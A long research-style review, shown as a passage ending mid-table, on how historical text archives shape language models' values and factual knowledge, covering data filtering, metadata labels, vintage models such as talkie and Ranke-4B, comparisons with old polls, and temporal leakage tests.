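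Library catalogues can supply only some of the missing dates. Cargnelutti and colleagues note that the catalogue dates for a periodical tend to cover its whole run. The entry for a journal that ran from 1850 to 1920 may therefore not show whether a particular volume was published before or after the American Civil War.

Old spelling and vocabulary help a model tell when a text was written, but many sentences could come from any decade. When a text gives no sign of its period, the model blends it with text from other periods. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) call this averaging in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. In their example, a basketball player changes teams, and a model trained on undated articles that name both teams has low confidence in either.

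Stating a date in the prompt may not fix the problem. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses implied it in only 1.7%. Ideally, the stated date would shift both. A chatbot told that it is 2026 could presumably still draw on associations from much older text.

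### How filters and deduplication change the weights

The formula uses each source's share of the text after cleaning, which can differ greatly from its share of the raw collection. If a filter keeps 40% of the web text and 10% of the archive, an archive that began with 2% of the tokens ends up with about 0.5%.

Many developers filter training data with a small model that scores each document for quality. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes the usual approach as keeping text that resembles sources the developer already considers good. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters they tested scored the rewritten pages higher on average. At a common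 threshold, 5% to just over 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, passed only after rewriting. They also examined one filter by subject and found that it favoured some, such as science, over others.

They did not test old prose, but such filters probably discard a good deal of it, because a sermon from 1870 reads very differently from Wikipedia. The old text most likely to pass is the most encyclopedic, so filtering would also change the archive's character. Chemistry textbooks might survive where editorials do not, and the archive would then influence a model's factual assumptions more than its values. A developer could check this by adapting a test from *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), which trains a second classifier to recognise book-like text and measures how the proportion of such text changes as the quality filter becomes stricter. For archives,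 the second classifier would need to recognise old prose.

Scanned text has to pass further filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model trained partly on scanned documents. Its pipeline gives each page a confidence score from the OCR program and has a separate classifier for pages with little information, such as indexes and bare reference lists. These precautions are sensible because the OCR program can produce text even for a blank page. But newspapers are likely to get the lowest confidence scores, so a strict threshold would remove more of the popular press than of a university library's books.

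A developer can change which era a corpus represents without using a quality filter. The 1.5-Pints developers started with about 650,000 American public-domain books dated 1521 to 1977 and worked backwards from the most recent until they had up to 4 billion tokens. If those books were as long on average as Harvard's, the developers would have kept only about 16,000, the most recent 2.5%.

Deduplication removes the extra weight of books that were reprinted often and news stories that dozens of papers carried. But it works unevenly on scanned text, because two scans of the same page may contain different OCR errors and so not match exactly.

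### Labelling text with its source or date

Developers can supply the missing information by putting a label in front of each document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each web page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average performance of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

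The labels also gave users some control over the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely. In the formula, a label is wording that occurs in only one source, so it gives that source nearly all the weight.

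Labels made of random characters worked as well as real addresses, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source. If so, a library could use shelf marks or collection numbers. But *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and labels for topic and format did not. Gao and colleagues had found that topic labels worked too, though theirs were specific phrases of two or three words. Because these findings disagree, it is uncertain whether a label as broad as a decade would help.

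Dhingra and colleagues tested date labels by training one model on news from 2010 to 2018 with the year before each passage, and another on the same text without years. On questions whose answers change over time, the labels modestly raised the score, from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after the training text ended. The advantage was smaller when the training text covered 2004 to 2018, and the researchers suggest that longer periods need larger models. An archive covering two centuries is a much harder case, although its language also changes more over that time.

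Labels are already used at commercial scale. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, the developers put each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text. Their description does not mention a date, so the type "Book" could cover both a Victorian novel and a textbook from 2020.

A developer might go further and label the archive during the main part of training, then leave it out of the final phase, which has no labels. Ideally, the model would answer from modern text by default and from the archive when the prompt included the archive's label. Gao and colleagues did not try this or study how labels interact with post-training. The separation also might not hold. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned to behave in a particular way after a certain prefix, the behaviour could spread to prompts without it. Earlier training on a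 different behaviour made the spread wider. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels helped with long prompts but not short ones, and most questions to a chatbot are short.

Separate models avoid the problem of shared parameters. *TiMoE* (2025) trains one expert network for each period and combines the experts whose training text is no later than the date of the query. This gives the developer partial control over the weights, but each expert has less text to learn from.

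### Predictions

For a neutrally worded question, the formula limits the change to the archive's share of the training tokens. An archive with 2% of the tokens can raise the probability of the older answer by at most two percentage points, and by less when the wording is modern. If researchers find a much larger shift on ordinary modern questions, it must have a cause that the formula leaves out, most likely shared parameters or the order of training.

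The largest changes should appear in answers to questions that use old-fashioned wording or concern subjects the web barely covers. A test that covers only well-known modern controversies could miss them. Small models will probably learn widely shared attitudes before particular facts.

Post-training adds many modern conversations, so the formula would give the archive very little weight when a prompt looks like a chat, but the older answers should return when the prompt looks like a page from an old book. If they do not, post-training has probably changed the model more deeply than the formula allows.

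A historical model is trained only on the archive, so it should give the older answer even to a question in modern words, provided it can interpret the question. It can therefore be used to measure pₖ(y|x), the probability of answer y to question x based on the old text alone. Adding the same books to a modern corpus would move a model's answers in the same direction, but usually much less.

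## What do models trained only on old text say about right and wrong?

On the few moral questions researchers have asked them, models trained only on old text mostly give answers that sound old-fashioned. This is good evidence that a model picks up the judgments in its training text when it has nothing else to learn from. It is much weaker evidence of what people believed in 1900 or 1930, because the models blend about a century of print. When researchers compared one model's moral judgments with early opinion polls, the two agreed barely more often than chance.

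### Word associations by decade

Researchers could measure attitudes in old text well before they had models that could answer questions. One method uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program calculates for each word so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared embeddings from successive decades of American text. They measured whether occupation names were closer to words for women or words for men, and found that this tracked women's share of each occupation in the US census. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames also changed, from words like "barbaric" in the 1910s to words like "passive" by the 1990s.

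The era of a text leaves a measurable trace in word embeddings, but an embedding gives only associations. If "nurse" lies close to "she" in text from 1920, we can't tell from the embedding whether the writers held the value that nursing was proper work for women or had just noticed the fact that most nurses were women.

Later models came closer to answering questions. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions StoriesLM, a 2024 family of 125 models, each trained on a longer stretch of historical text than the one before. These models are encoders, which process text but do not generate it. A generative model can produce a verdict and a reason for it, so researchers can check whether the reason is a moral one.

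### Why not ask a modern model to play the part?

Training a model from scratch takes a lot of text and computing, whereas any modern chatbot will write in the voice of 1914 on request. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether this kind of prompting works. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate program they had trained to date prose then estimated the year of each continuation.

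The date estimates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century. The researchers compared each model's estimates with those for real passages from the period, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when the prompt contained one example of period prose and 0.350 when it contained twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

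Fine-tuning did much better on this test. After further training on about 2,000 passages from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, and the dating program could no longer tell its output from real period text, though human readers still could. For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues picked 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and beri-beri, which was often attributed to a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, always leaving out the questions they would test it on. Expert readers then saw four unlabelled answers to a question and had to pick the one from a period source.

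| Source of the answer | How often readers took it for the original |
|---|---|
| Real prose from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

An earlier version of the test failed. Three experts judged answers one at a time as plausible or anachronistic, and they agreed only moderately. Among other things, they had to decide "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone who grades a historical model's values by their own judgement has the same problem.

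The finding about prompting is already partly out of date. *Chronologic*, a benchmark built in 2026 by the same three researchers and four others, includes newer commercial models, which imitate period style very well. When GPT-6 is prompted for a text from 1884, software that estimates when a text was written usually dates the result to within four years of 1884. But the models still exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. Women in their stories are too pious, and characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody at the time would have. A researcher who asked one of these models for the moral views of 1884 would therefore partly be measuring what people today believe about 1884.

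Hindsight is another reason to train from scratch. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove what a model knows about later events. They compare such a model to a historian writing about the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed. Hindsight affects moral judgments as well as factual ones. A model that has learned what eugenics led to will probably judge a eugenic proposal from 1912 more harshly than most readers did at the time, even if the prompt tells it to forget everything since.

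Levine and colleagues built talkie for a different reason. Modern models have all learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote, so it is hard to know which of their habits come from human language in general and which come from the web. A model that had learned nothing from the web, even indirectly, could help to separate the two.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues call such models "vintage" language models, a phrase they credit to the AI safety researcher Owain Evans. Others call them "history LLMs" or "historically-bounded" models. The sizes and dates below come mainly from lists in *Wieszcz-XIX* and in the paper by Luo and colleagues, whose own model is TypewriterLM.

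| Model | Training text ends in | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | up to 1.2 billion |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 774 million |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion |

Talkie is the largest of these models. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff for copyright reasons, so it has no special meaning in the history of morals.

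They also trained a modern twin, with the same design and training compute, on recent web text. According to its public download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin learned from 260 billion tokens of FineWeb and is meant for controlled comparisons.

Suppose that talkie disapproves of a married woman taking a job and GPT-5.5 approves. The old text could explain some of the difference, but so could the far greater computing behind GPT-5.5, or the extensive post-training OpenAI used to make it a helpful and inoffensive assistant. The twin is useful because it had neither the extra computing nor the extensive post-training. If its base model approves of the job and talkie's base model does not, the difference must come from the training text, apart from chance variation between training runs.

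Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests overall, but Levine and colleagues found that the two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Differences in their moral answers are therefore less likely to result from one model's weaker language understanding.

Even comparing talkie with its twin doesn't isolate the effect of the text's age, because text from before 1931 differs from web text in other ways too. Talkie was trained on error-ridden scans of edited, printed text, while the twin was trained on clean digital text, much of it unedited. If talkie is stricter about premarital sex, the reason could be that people born in, say, 1850 wrote its training text, or that publishers in any period print fewer frank opinions than people post online. A second twin trained on scans of recent printed books would separate the effect of age from that of the medium, but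 nobody seems to have built one.

No one seems to have published a study that uses the existing twin to measure values, either. The closest results are in *Chronologic*, which measures how well each model fits period writing. For each question, it checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a real answer from a period text than to several wrong or anachronistic ones.

| Type of question | Talkie, base model | Modern twin |
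|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

With size and design held constant, the old text roughly doubled the score on the first two types. The effect was smaller for knowledge and inference, where style matters less. Both models are free to download, so asking them a set of moral questions would be cheap. It would also be a much better test than comparing talkie with a commercial chatbot.

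### What the developers of Ranke-4B report

The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and were each trained on 80 billion tokens. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like these reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and normative judgments of their period more reliably than a modern model given a historical prompt. They also hope to use them to measure attitudes from before surveys existed.

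They give no figures for this claim, so it is best taken as the considered impression of people who know the models well. The evidence from other languages is of the same kind. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. The Polish models come with a similar warning. Three teams noticed much the same thing in text from very different places, which gives the claim some support. But developers who expect old prejudices will notice them, and may not count the mild or humane answers.

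Comparing the Ranke models could still be a better test than studying any single model. They are the same size but have different cutoff dates for their training text, so if their answers to moral questions changed from one version to the next, there would be few explanations other than the date. Yakura and colleagues suggest using a series of models like this, with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, to separate the effect of the date from everything else about a model.

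The version trained on text up to 1946 has another advantage, because that text overlaps with the first decade of Gallup's polling. Researchers could ask the model about working wives and compare its answer with what Americans told pollsters in those years. The model was presumably also trained on everything the 1913 version was, so most of its text would be much older than the polls and the comparison would be rough.

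### Talkie's verdicts on twelve poll questions

The most detailed study of a historical model's moral judgments so far is *Time Machine Experiments*, in which Yakura and colleagues put twelve items to talkie and GPT-5.5. Eight came from Gallup questions first asked between 1936 and 1969. The other four came from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. The items concern:

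- paid work for married women, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- premarital sex, same-sex relations and interracial marriage
- the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- capital punishment, the spanking of children and police permits for buying guns

When the researchers let talkie continue its verdict with "because", it tended to restate the verdict as the reason. They therefore used one prompt to get a one-word judgment and a second that inserted that word and continued with "The reason is that". From the 25 completions for each item, they chose one to represent the model, giving priority to the verdict it gave most often.

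The wording of the prompts also caused problems. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if it were about giving birth, so the researchers had to add the word "deliberately". Talkie also completed sentences about the amount the government spends on relief with words like "large", which describe the spending without judging it. Both problems were easy to fix once someone noticed them. But in an automated test with hundreds of items, people might not check the answers, and a judgement about childbirth would be recorded as one about abortion.

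The researchers tried two to five wordings of each item, solely to find one that talkie could complete sensibly. They did not report whether its verdict changed with the wording, so the results do not quite establish the model's values.

GPT-5.5 gave the opposite verdict to talkie on ten of the twelve items, which is still a strong contrast. The wording of most of talkie's answers is not public, but the three the paper prints in full, on the death penalty, spanking and interracial marriage, all fit the popular picture of the period.

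It is also unclear which version of talkie produced the answers. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, but another describes the deployed system as instruction-tuned. The tuned version was trained partly on Claude's grades, which could have softened its judgments or changed the reasons it gives.

#### The check against old polls

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available result for each of the eight Gallup items. The direction agreed on five. Abortion was one of the three mismatches, but they say that comparison is not strictly fair, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case and the sentence was general. Without it, five of seven agree.

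Matching five out of eight polls is not much, since someone who tossed a coin for each item would match at least five 36% of the time. The published counts also don't rule out that GPT-5.5 matched the old polls as often as talkie did. The two models took the same side on only two of the twelve items, so they must have differed on at least six of the eight from Gallup. Given talkie's five matches, GPT-5.5 must have matched between one and five of the eight.

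The polls may explain some of the misses, since none dates from the period of the training text. The item on premarital sex comes from 1969, nearly four decades after talkie's text ends, which is long enough for opinion to reverse, as it did on working wives. On some of the items it missed, talkie could therefore be reflecting its own period correctly, with public opinion having changed later. Yakura and colleagues similarly treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice rather than a test against the opinions of its era.

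So the contrast with GPT-5.5 is large even though the match with recorded opinion is weak. These findings are compatible, since a model's answers can be unfamiliar without reflecting what the American public thought in 1936.

### What talking to talkie changed

People tend to believe that morality has declined, although their survey answers about the morals of those around them have stayed fairly stable over the years. In their trial, Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with talkie would weaken this belief. The 240 participants, who lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, chatted with one of the two models and then tried to predict its verdict and reason on four of the twelve items. They had up to three attempts at each, with feedback, and then chatted again.

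Talkie users' ratings of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell by 0.83 points, compared with 0.15 among GPT-5.5 users. The talkie group had rated people today 0.80 points below people of a century ago before the session, but rated the two almost equally afterwards. The share who said outright that people value morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% in the talkie group and from 54% to 50% in the GPT-5.5 group.

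Participants knew they were talking to a historical model, which may have contributed to the effect. They also chose the subjects of their free conversations, and those talking to talkie mostly asked about women, race, homosexuality and immigration, presumably because they expected its worst views on those subjects. The ratings were about kindness and honesty, which came up only indirectly. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell, and by more than in the other group, although talkie has no information about 2006. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their opinion of people in 1930 adjusted their ratings for the years in between to fit.

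The trial also produced some evidence about talkie, although it was designed to measure people. Participants' best scores for predicting answers averaged 4.27 out of 5 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. Modern people therefore did not find talkie's morality very hard to work out, at least with feedback.

In some conversations, participants found that talkie's answers supported equality in the abstract but then described particular groups as unequal. Many nineteenth-century authors contradicted themselves in the same way, so the inconsistency could come directly from the training text. A test with only a general question about whether all people are equal would miss it and might score talkie as quite modern. Any test of an archive's effect on values probably needs questions about both equality in general and particular groups.

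Some participants thought GPT-5.5's emphasis on autonomy, equality and preventing harm showed a liberal bias. Its answers also reflect the values of a particular time and place, but most of its users share those values and so are less likely to notice them.

### How far can the answers stand for an era?

Talkie's answers may not reflect the views of a person from 1930. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tried the model before its release, reports in his Res Obscura essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked 100 copies of it what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. Asked for the current president, talkie might name Herbert Hoover, but in another answer it named James Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. If its moral outlook also dates from around 1860, the Gallup polls are at least 76 years too late for it, rather than six.

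Breen thinks post-training explains some of this. One of the etiquette manuals used to shape talkie's conversational manner dates from 1859, and that manner seems older than the model's knowledge. The base model may have a later outlook, so researchers who want to know what the archive contributes should test that version. Temporal leakage has the opposite effect, because text from after the cutoff date makes a model's outlook more modern.

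*Chronologic* measured how well models can match their answers to a particular time between 1831 and 1930. Each question came with a context, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897, and a program estimated each answer's date from its style.

| Model | Date fidelity (100 is best) | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| Talkie, after post-training | 87.7 | 12.6 |
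| Kimi K3 | 94.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 |

Talkie's answers were too modern by an average of nearly 13 years after post-training and 30 before it. This doesn't contradict Breen's median of 1860, because the two tests measure different things. Talkie tends to place itself in the mid-nineteenth century when a prompt gives no date, but it drifts towards later decades when the prompt specifies one. This is probably because publishers produced more books in those decades, so they make up more of its training text. Training only on old text does not teach a model which parts of that text are older than others.

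Blending text from different decades makes a model's mixed answers to moral questions hard to interpret. Talkie's mixed completions on euthanasia and spanking could mean that authors disagreed throughout the century, or that most took one side in 1840 and most took the other in 1925.

People who lived at the same time also disagreed. One *Chronologic* question is about how central Thomas Macaulay, the British politician who argued for English-language schooling in India, was to the emergence of Western education there. The period answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who gives the credit to Indians because they had founded the Hindu College long before. One of the wrong options comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both are authentic period sources, so a historical model that gives one answer has to favour one of them, and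 the colonial view probably has more printed text supporting it.

The imbalance shows in the characters talkie adopts. When Breen asked 70 copies for their profession, age and place of residence, the characters they described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often lived in London. Typical professions were physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a man who set type for a printer). These are roughly the people who wrote and produced printed English in the nineteenth century. *Chronologic* also warns that its own questions come from published writing and so mostly reflect elite experience. Its researchers looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Madras, Peking and Tokyo, but they still do not claim to cover the written culture of the period.

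All this is a serious problem for a historian who wants to know what most people thought, but a smaller one for a developer who wants to predict how an archive would change a modern model. The modern model would learn from much the same print, in which physicians and gentlemen are over-represented, so its answers could reflect their opinions. For this prediction, it matters less whether most people in 1900 objected to a wife having a paid job than whether most of the surviving pages contain that objection. A developer who used talkie to make the prediction would still need to allow for the difference in sources, because the Harvard books contain little of the journalism that talkie learned from.

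Researchers could reduce the blending by varying the context of a question. Breen found that wording alone can shift talkie's output within its range. A prompt with an old-fashioned capital letter produced a rhyming poem in the manner of Tennyson, and a more modern prompt produced one that talkie attributed to the *New York Times*. *Chronologic* proposes a more systematic experiment on manners. Researchers would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to each piece as the stated year, country and type of book change. This could show, for example, that novels already treated as normal behaviour that conduct books still condemned. The *Chronologic* researchers think that no model they tested, including talkie, fits period writing closely enough yet to provide a firm basis for such an experiment.

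## How does the age of the text affect what a model takes to be true?

A model trained only on old text contains little information about later events, and researchers can measure this gap more precisely than the model's moral views. Adding an archive to a modern model's training data could supply knowledge of the past that the web lacks, but it could also lead the model to present outdated science or medicine as current, or to get the current year wrong. Controlled experiments support the idea that archives can restore missing knowledge, but they used only small models. Models sometimes repeat superseded medical advice, but the studies cover advice from the last 25 years, not from old archives. There is almost no evidence on whether an archive would make a modern model get the year wrong.

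### Measuring surprise

One way to test what a model knows about an event is to measure how badly it predicts a description of it. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

P(text) is the probability the model gives the whole description, the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. The ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes it possible to compare models that split text differently.

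The description "The Suez Canal opens" is 20 bytes long. If a model treats each word as one token and gives the four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4,096, 1/2 and 1/256, they take 3, 12, 1 and 8 bits. The total is 24 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. A model whose training text never mentioned the canal might give "Suez" a probability of 1/65,536 (16 bits) and "Canal" 1/64 (6 bits). With the other two probabilities unchanged, its total would be 33 bits, or 1.65 bits per byte.

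Luo and colleagues used this measure on HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that they took from Wikipedia's timelines. They tested several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913. For each historical model, surprise began to rise around its cutoff and stayed higher for later events. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries.

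The rise starts slightly before the cutoff, probably because it takes time for people to write about an event. By 1913, people had been writing about the Battle of Waterloo for almost a century, but about the sinking of the *Titanic* for only a year. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise increased after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

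New words can raise the surprise score, just as new facts can. A description of an event from 1955 might mention television or antibiotics, words to which a model trained on text from before 1914 would assign a low probability even if the event were unremarkable. The score also doesn't measure whether the model would treat the description as true.

### Recall and leakage

A rise in average surprise cannot rule out leakage of a few later facts, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models what each event was and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could date correctly, and the same Gemini model marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. These are the results for each model's post-trained version, where the researchers tested one:

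| Model (cutoff) | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1875) | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox (1899) | 1.67 | 2.25 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 1.54 | 2.19 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
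| Talkie (1930) | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero in the last column is almost no evidence that its training text is free of leaks from after its cutoff, because the test can detect a leak only if the model can recall what it was trained on. The model recalled about 0.5% of the events before its cutoff, even by the relaxed standard. If text about a tenth of the 1,350 later events had leaked into its training data, and it recalled those equally well, its expected score would be less than one correct answer.

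The same reasoning gives rough estimates for the stronger models. TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones, so text about roughly 3% of the later events may have leaked. For talkie the figure is just under 2%. Both estimates are probably too low, because a leaked event is likely to appear only once or twice in the training text, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears there strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

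Recall also depends on a model's ability to answer questions. Talkie met the strict standard for 2.9% of earlier events before post-training and 34.5% afterwards. The base model presumably already had most of that knowledge, although post-training included conversations with Claude, which may have added some facts.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks of later knowledge, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act, to serials that the catalogue dates by their first year, even for later issues. They also warn that their test would miss leaked social values. A model could show no knowledge of later events when tested and still have picked up attitudes from the 1960s.

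### Why talkie knows less than its modern twin

Talkie scores lower than its modern twin on standard tests of knowledge, partly because some questions require knowledge that no text from before 1931 could contain, such as the structure of DNA. When Levine and colleagues removed these questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

They suspect that the rest comes from poor OCR and differences in subject matter. Both explanations are plausible, because their experiments showed that OCR errors greatly slow learning, and many test facts will appear too rarely for a model to learn them in a corpus with plenty of case law and few science lessons. But they have not measured how much each contributes.

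The wording of the tests could also affect scores. Luo and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for an everyday scene. Removing modern topics changed the scores very little. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining items in the style and setting of an earlier period, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But Talkie's score hardly changed, so modern wording probably explains only a small part of its own gap.

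A model trained on old text may also score lower because the accepted answer has changed. A question about what causes most stomach ulcers contains no modern words and would have made sense in 1930, so a filter for anachronisms could easily miss it. The answer key would list bacteria, but the model would probably answer diet or worry. Its lower score would then reflect a different factual prior rather than a failure to learn.

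### Adding the missing decades to a Chinese model

To test whether an archive restores knowledge, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. *Lüshi-1840* comes closest to this comparison. It describes a classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 books selected for having been composed before 1840.

The open collections of old Chinese books have no publication dates. A first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model's training text was supposed to end at 1840, but when prompted with a list of emperors' reign names, the model continued the list to the reign that began in 1851. For the second attempt, a modern language model sorted the books using their titles, categories and opening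 lines, and further rules removed passages that looked too recent.

The researcher tested the new cutoff with a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. It covers events year by year in classical Chinese, so the style changes much less at the cutoff than it would in modern event descriptions. The researcher divided Lüshi-1840's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. This ratio rose 38%, from 0.96 for events up to 1820 to 1.33 for events after 1840. The same calculation for four other modern models gave a change of 1% or less.

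The rise began in the 1820s, two decades early. Court chronicles make up most of the Qing material in the training text, and they stop in 1820 because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. So even when every book predates the cutoff, the model's knowledge can end earlier than the cutoff suggests.

The study then trained smaller models, with 294 million parameters, to see what adding later text would do. One was trained on text up to 1840, and another on the same text plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books, a 2.7% increase. The extra text cut the rise in surprise after 1840 from 33% to 16%. The two models stayed within 2% of each other for every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. Adding a small archive thus improved the model's predictions for the decades it covered and barely changed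 them for earlier ones.

Some of this improvement could come from familiar wording, because the later historians drew heavily on the same court records. The gain did not extend to a second test, in which the models had to pick the right courtesy name from four for people born in 1840 or later. Educated Chinese men had a courtesy name, which biographies usually state at the start. The models with and without the added text both scored 34%, while guessing would give 25%. Court records seldom mention courtesy names, so the added text contained little information about them.

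The full-sized Lüshi-1840 chose the right courtesy name for 82% of people who died before 1800, compared with 73% for the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that general-purpose models still have gaps an archive could fill. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an archive added to a large modern model, which has already been trained on a lot of text about the past.

### Modern models and old weather reports

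Modern models also make systematic mistakes about the past. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested six models on 702 quotations about the weather, dating from 1500 to 2000. Most were in German, from chronicles, newspapers and official records. The models had to estimate from each quotation the month's temperature relative to the local norm, on an index from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). Climate historians had already worked out the index for each month.

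All six models' estimates became warmer relative to the historians' index as the quotations became more recent, by between 0.13 points per century (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models were on average 0.30 to 0.68 points too cold on sixteenth-century quotations and 0.20 to 1.01 points too warm on those from 1900 to 1949. The trend is small, and the year of the quotation explains only about 1–5% of the variation in the errors.

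Creanga and Dinu attribute this to a present-day assumption that overrides the evidence in the quotation. When they removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and retested four of the models, the trend hardly changed. However, old spellings such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow) remained, so the models could still have inferred roughly how old the text was.

All six models' estimates were too cold before 1800, whereas if the models assumed that past weather was like today's, their estimates should be too warm in every century. A better explanation may be that the models have learned a simple account in which the past was cold and the world then warmed, and they apply it to individual months. That account is broadly right about the climate, but it is a poor guide to whether January 1560 was cold for its time. Words for a severe frost or a mild winter may also have changed meaning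 over five centuries, a possibility Creanga and Dinu leave for later work.

More old text would not necessarily correct this. The study tested GHisBERT, an encoder trained from scratch on historical German, and its estimates had essentially no correlation with the index (−0.02) even after fine-tuning on this task. A simple method based on word frequencies reached 0.32. Worked examples were more useful. When the researchers gave Gemini three similar quotations from before 1850 with their index values, its correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.41 and its average error fell from 1.72 to 1.44 points, though the test set was slightly larger. An archive that pairs weather diaries with measurements may therefore help more than one with the diaries alone.

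### Countries that changed

Models can also know what a society is like today without knowing how it became that way. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), researchers asked four models how people in 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey. The survey covers religion, authority, tolerance and similar subjects, and the study used results from about 1999 to 2023. The task tests the models' factual knowledge of other people's values, not the models' own values.

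The researchers combined ten questions into two scales and used them as the axes of a map. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Years behind latest survey | Share of change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
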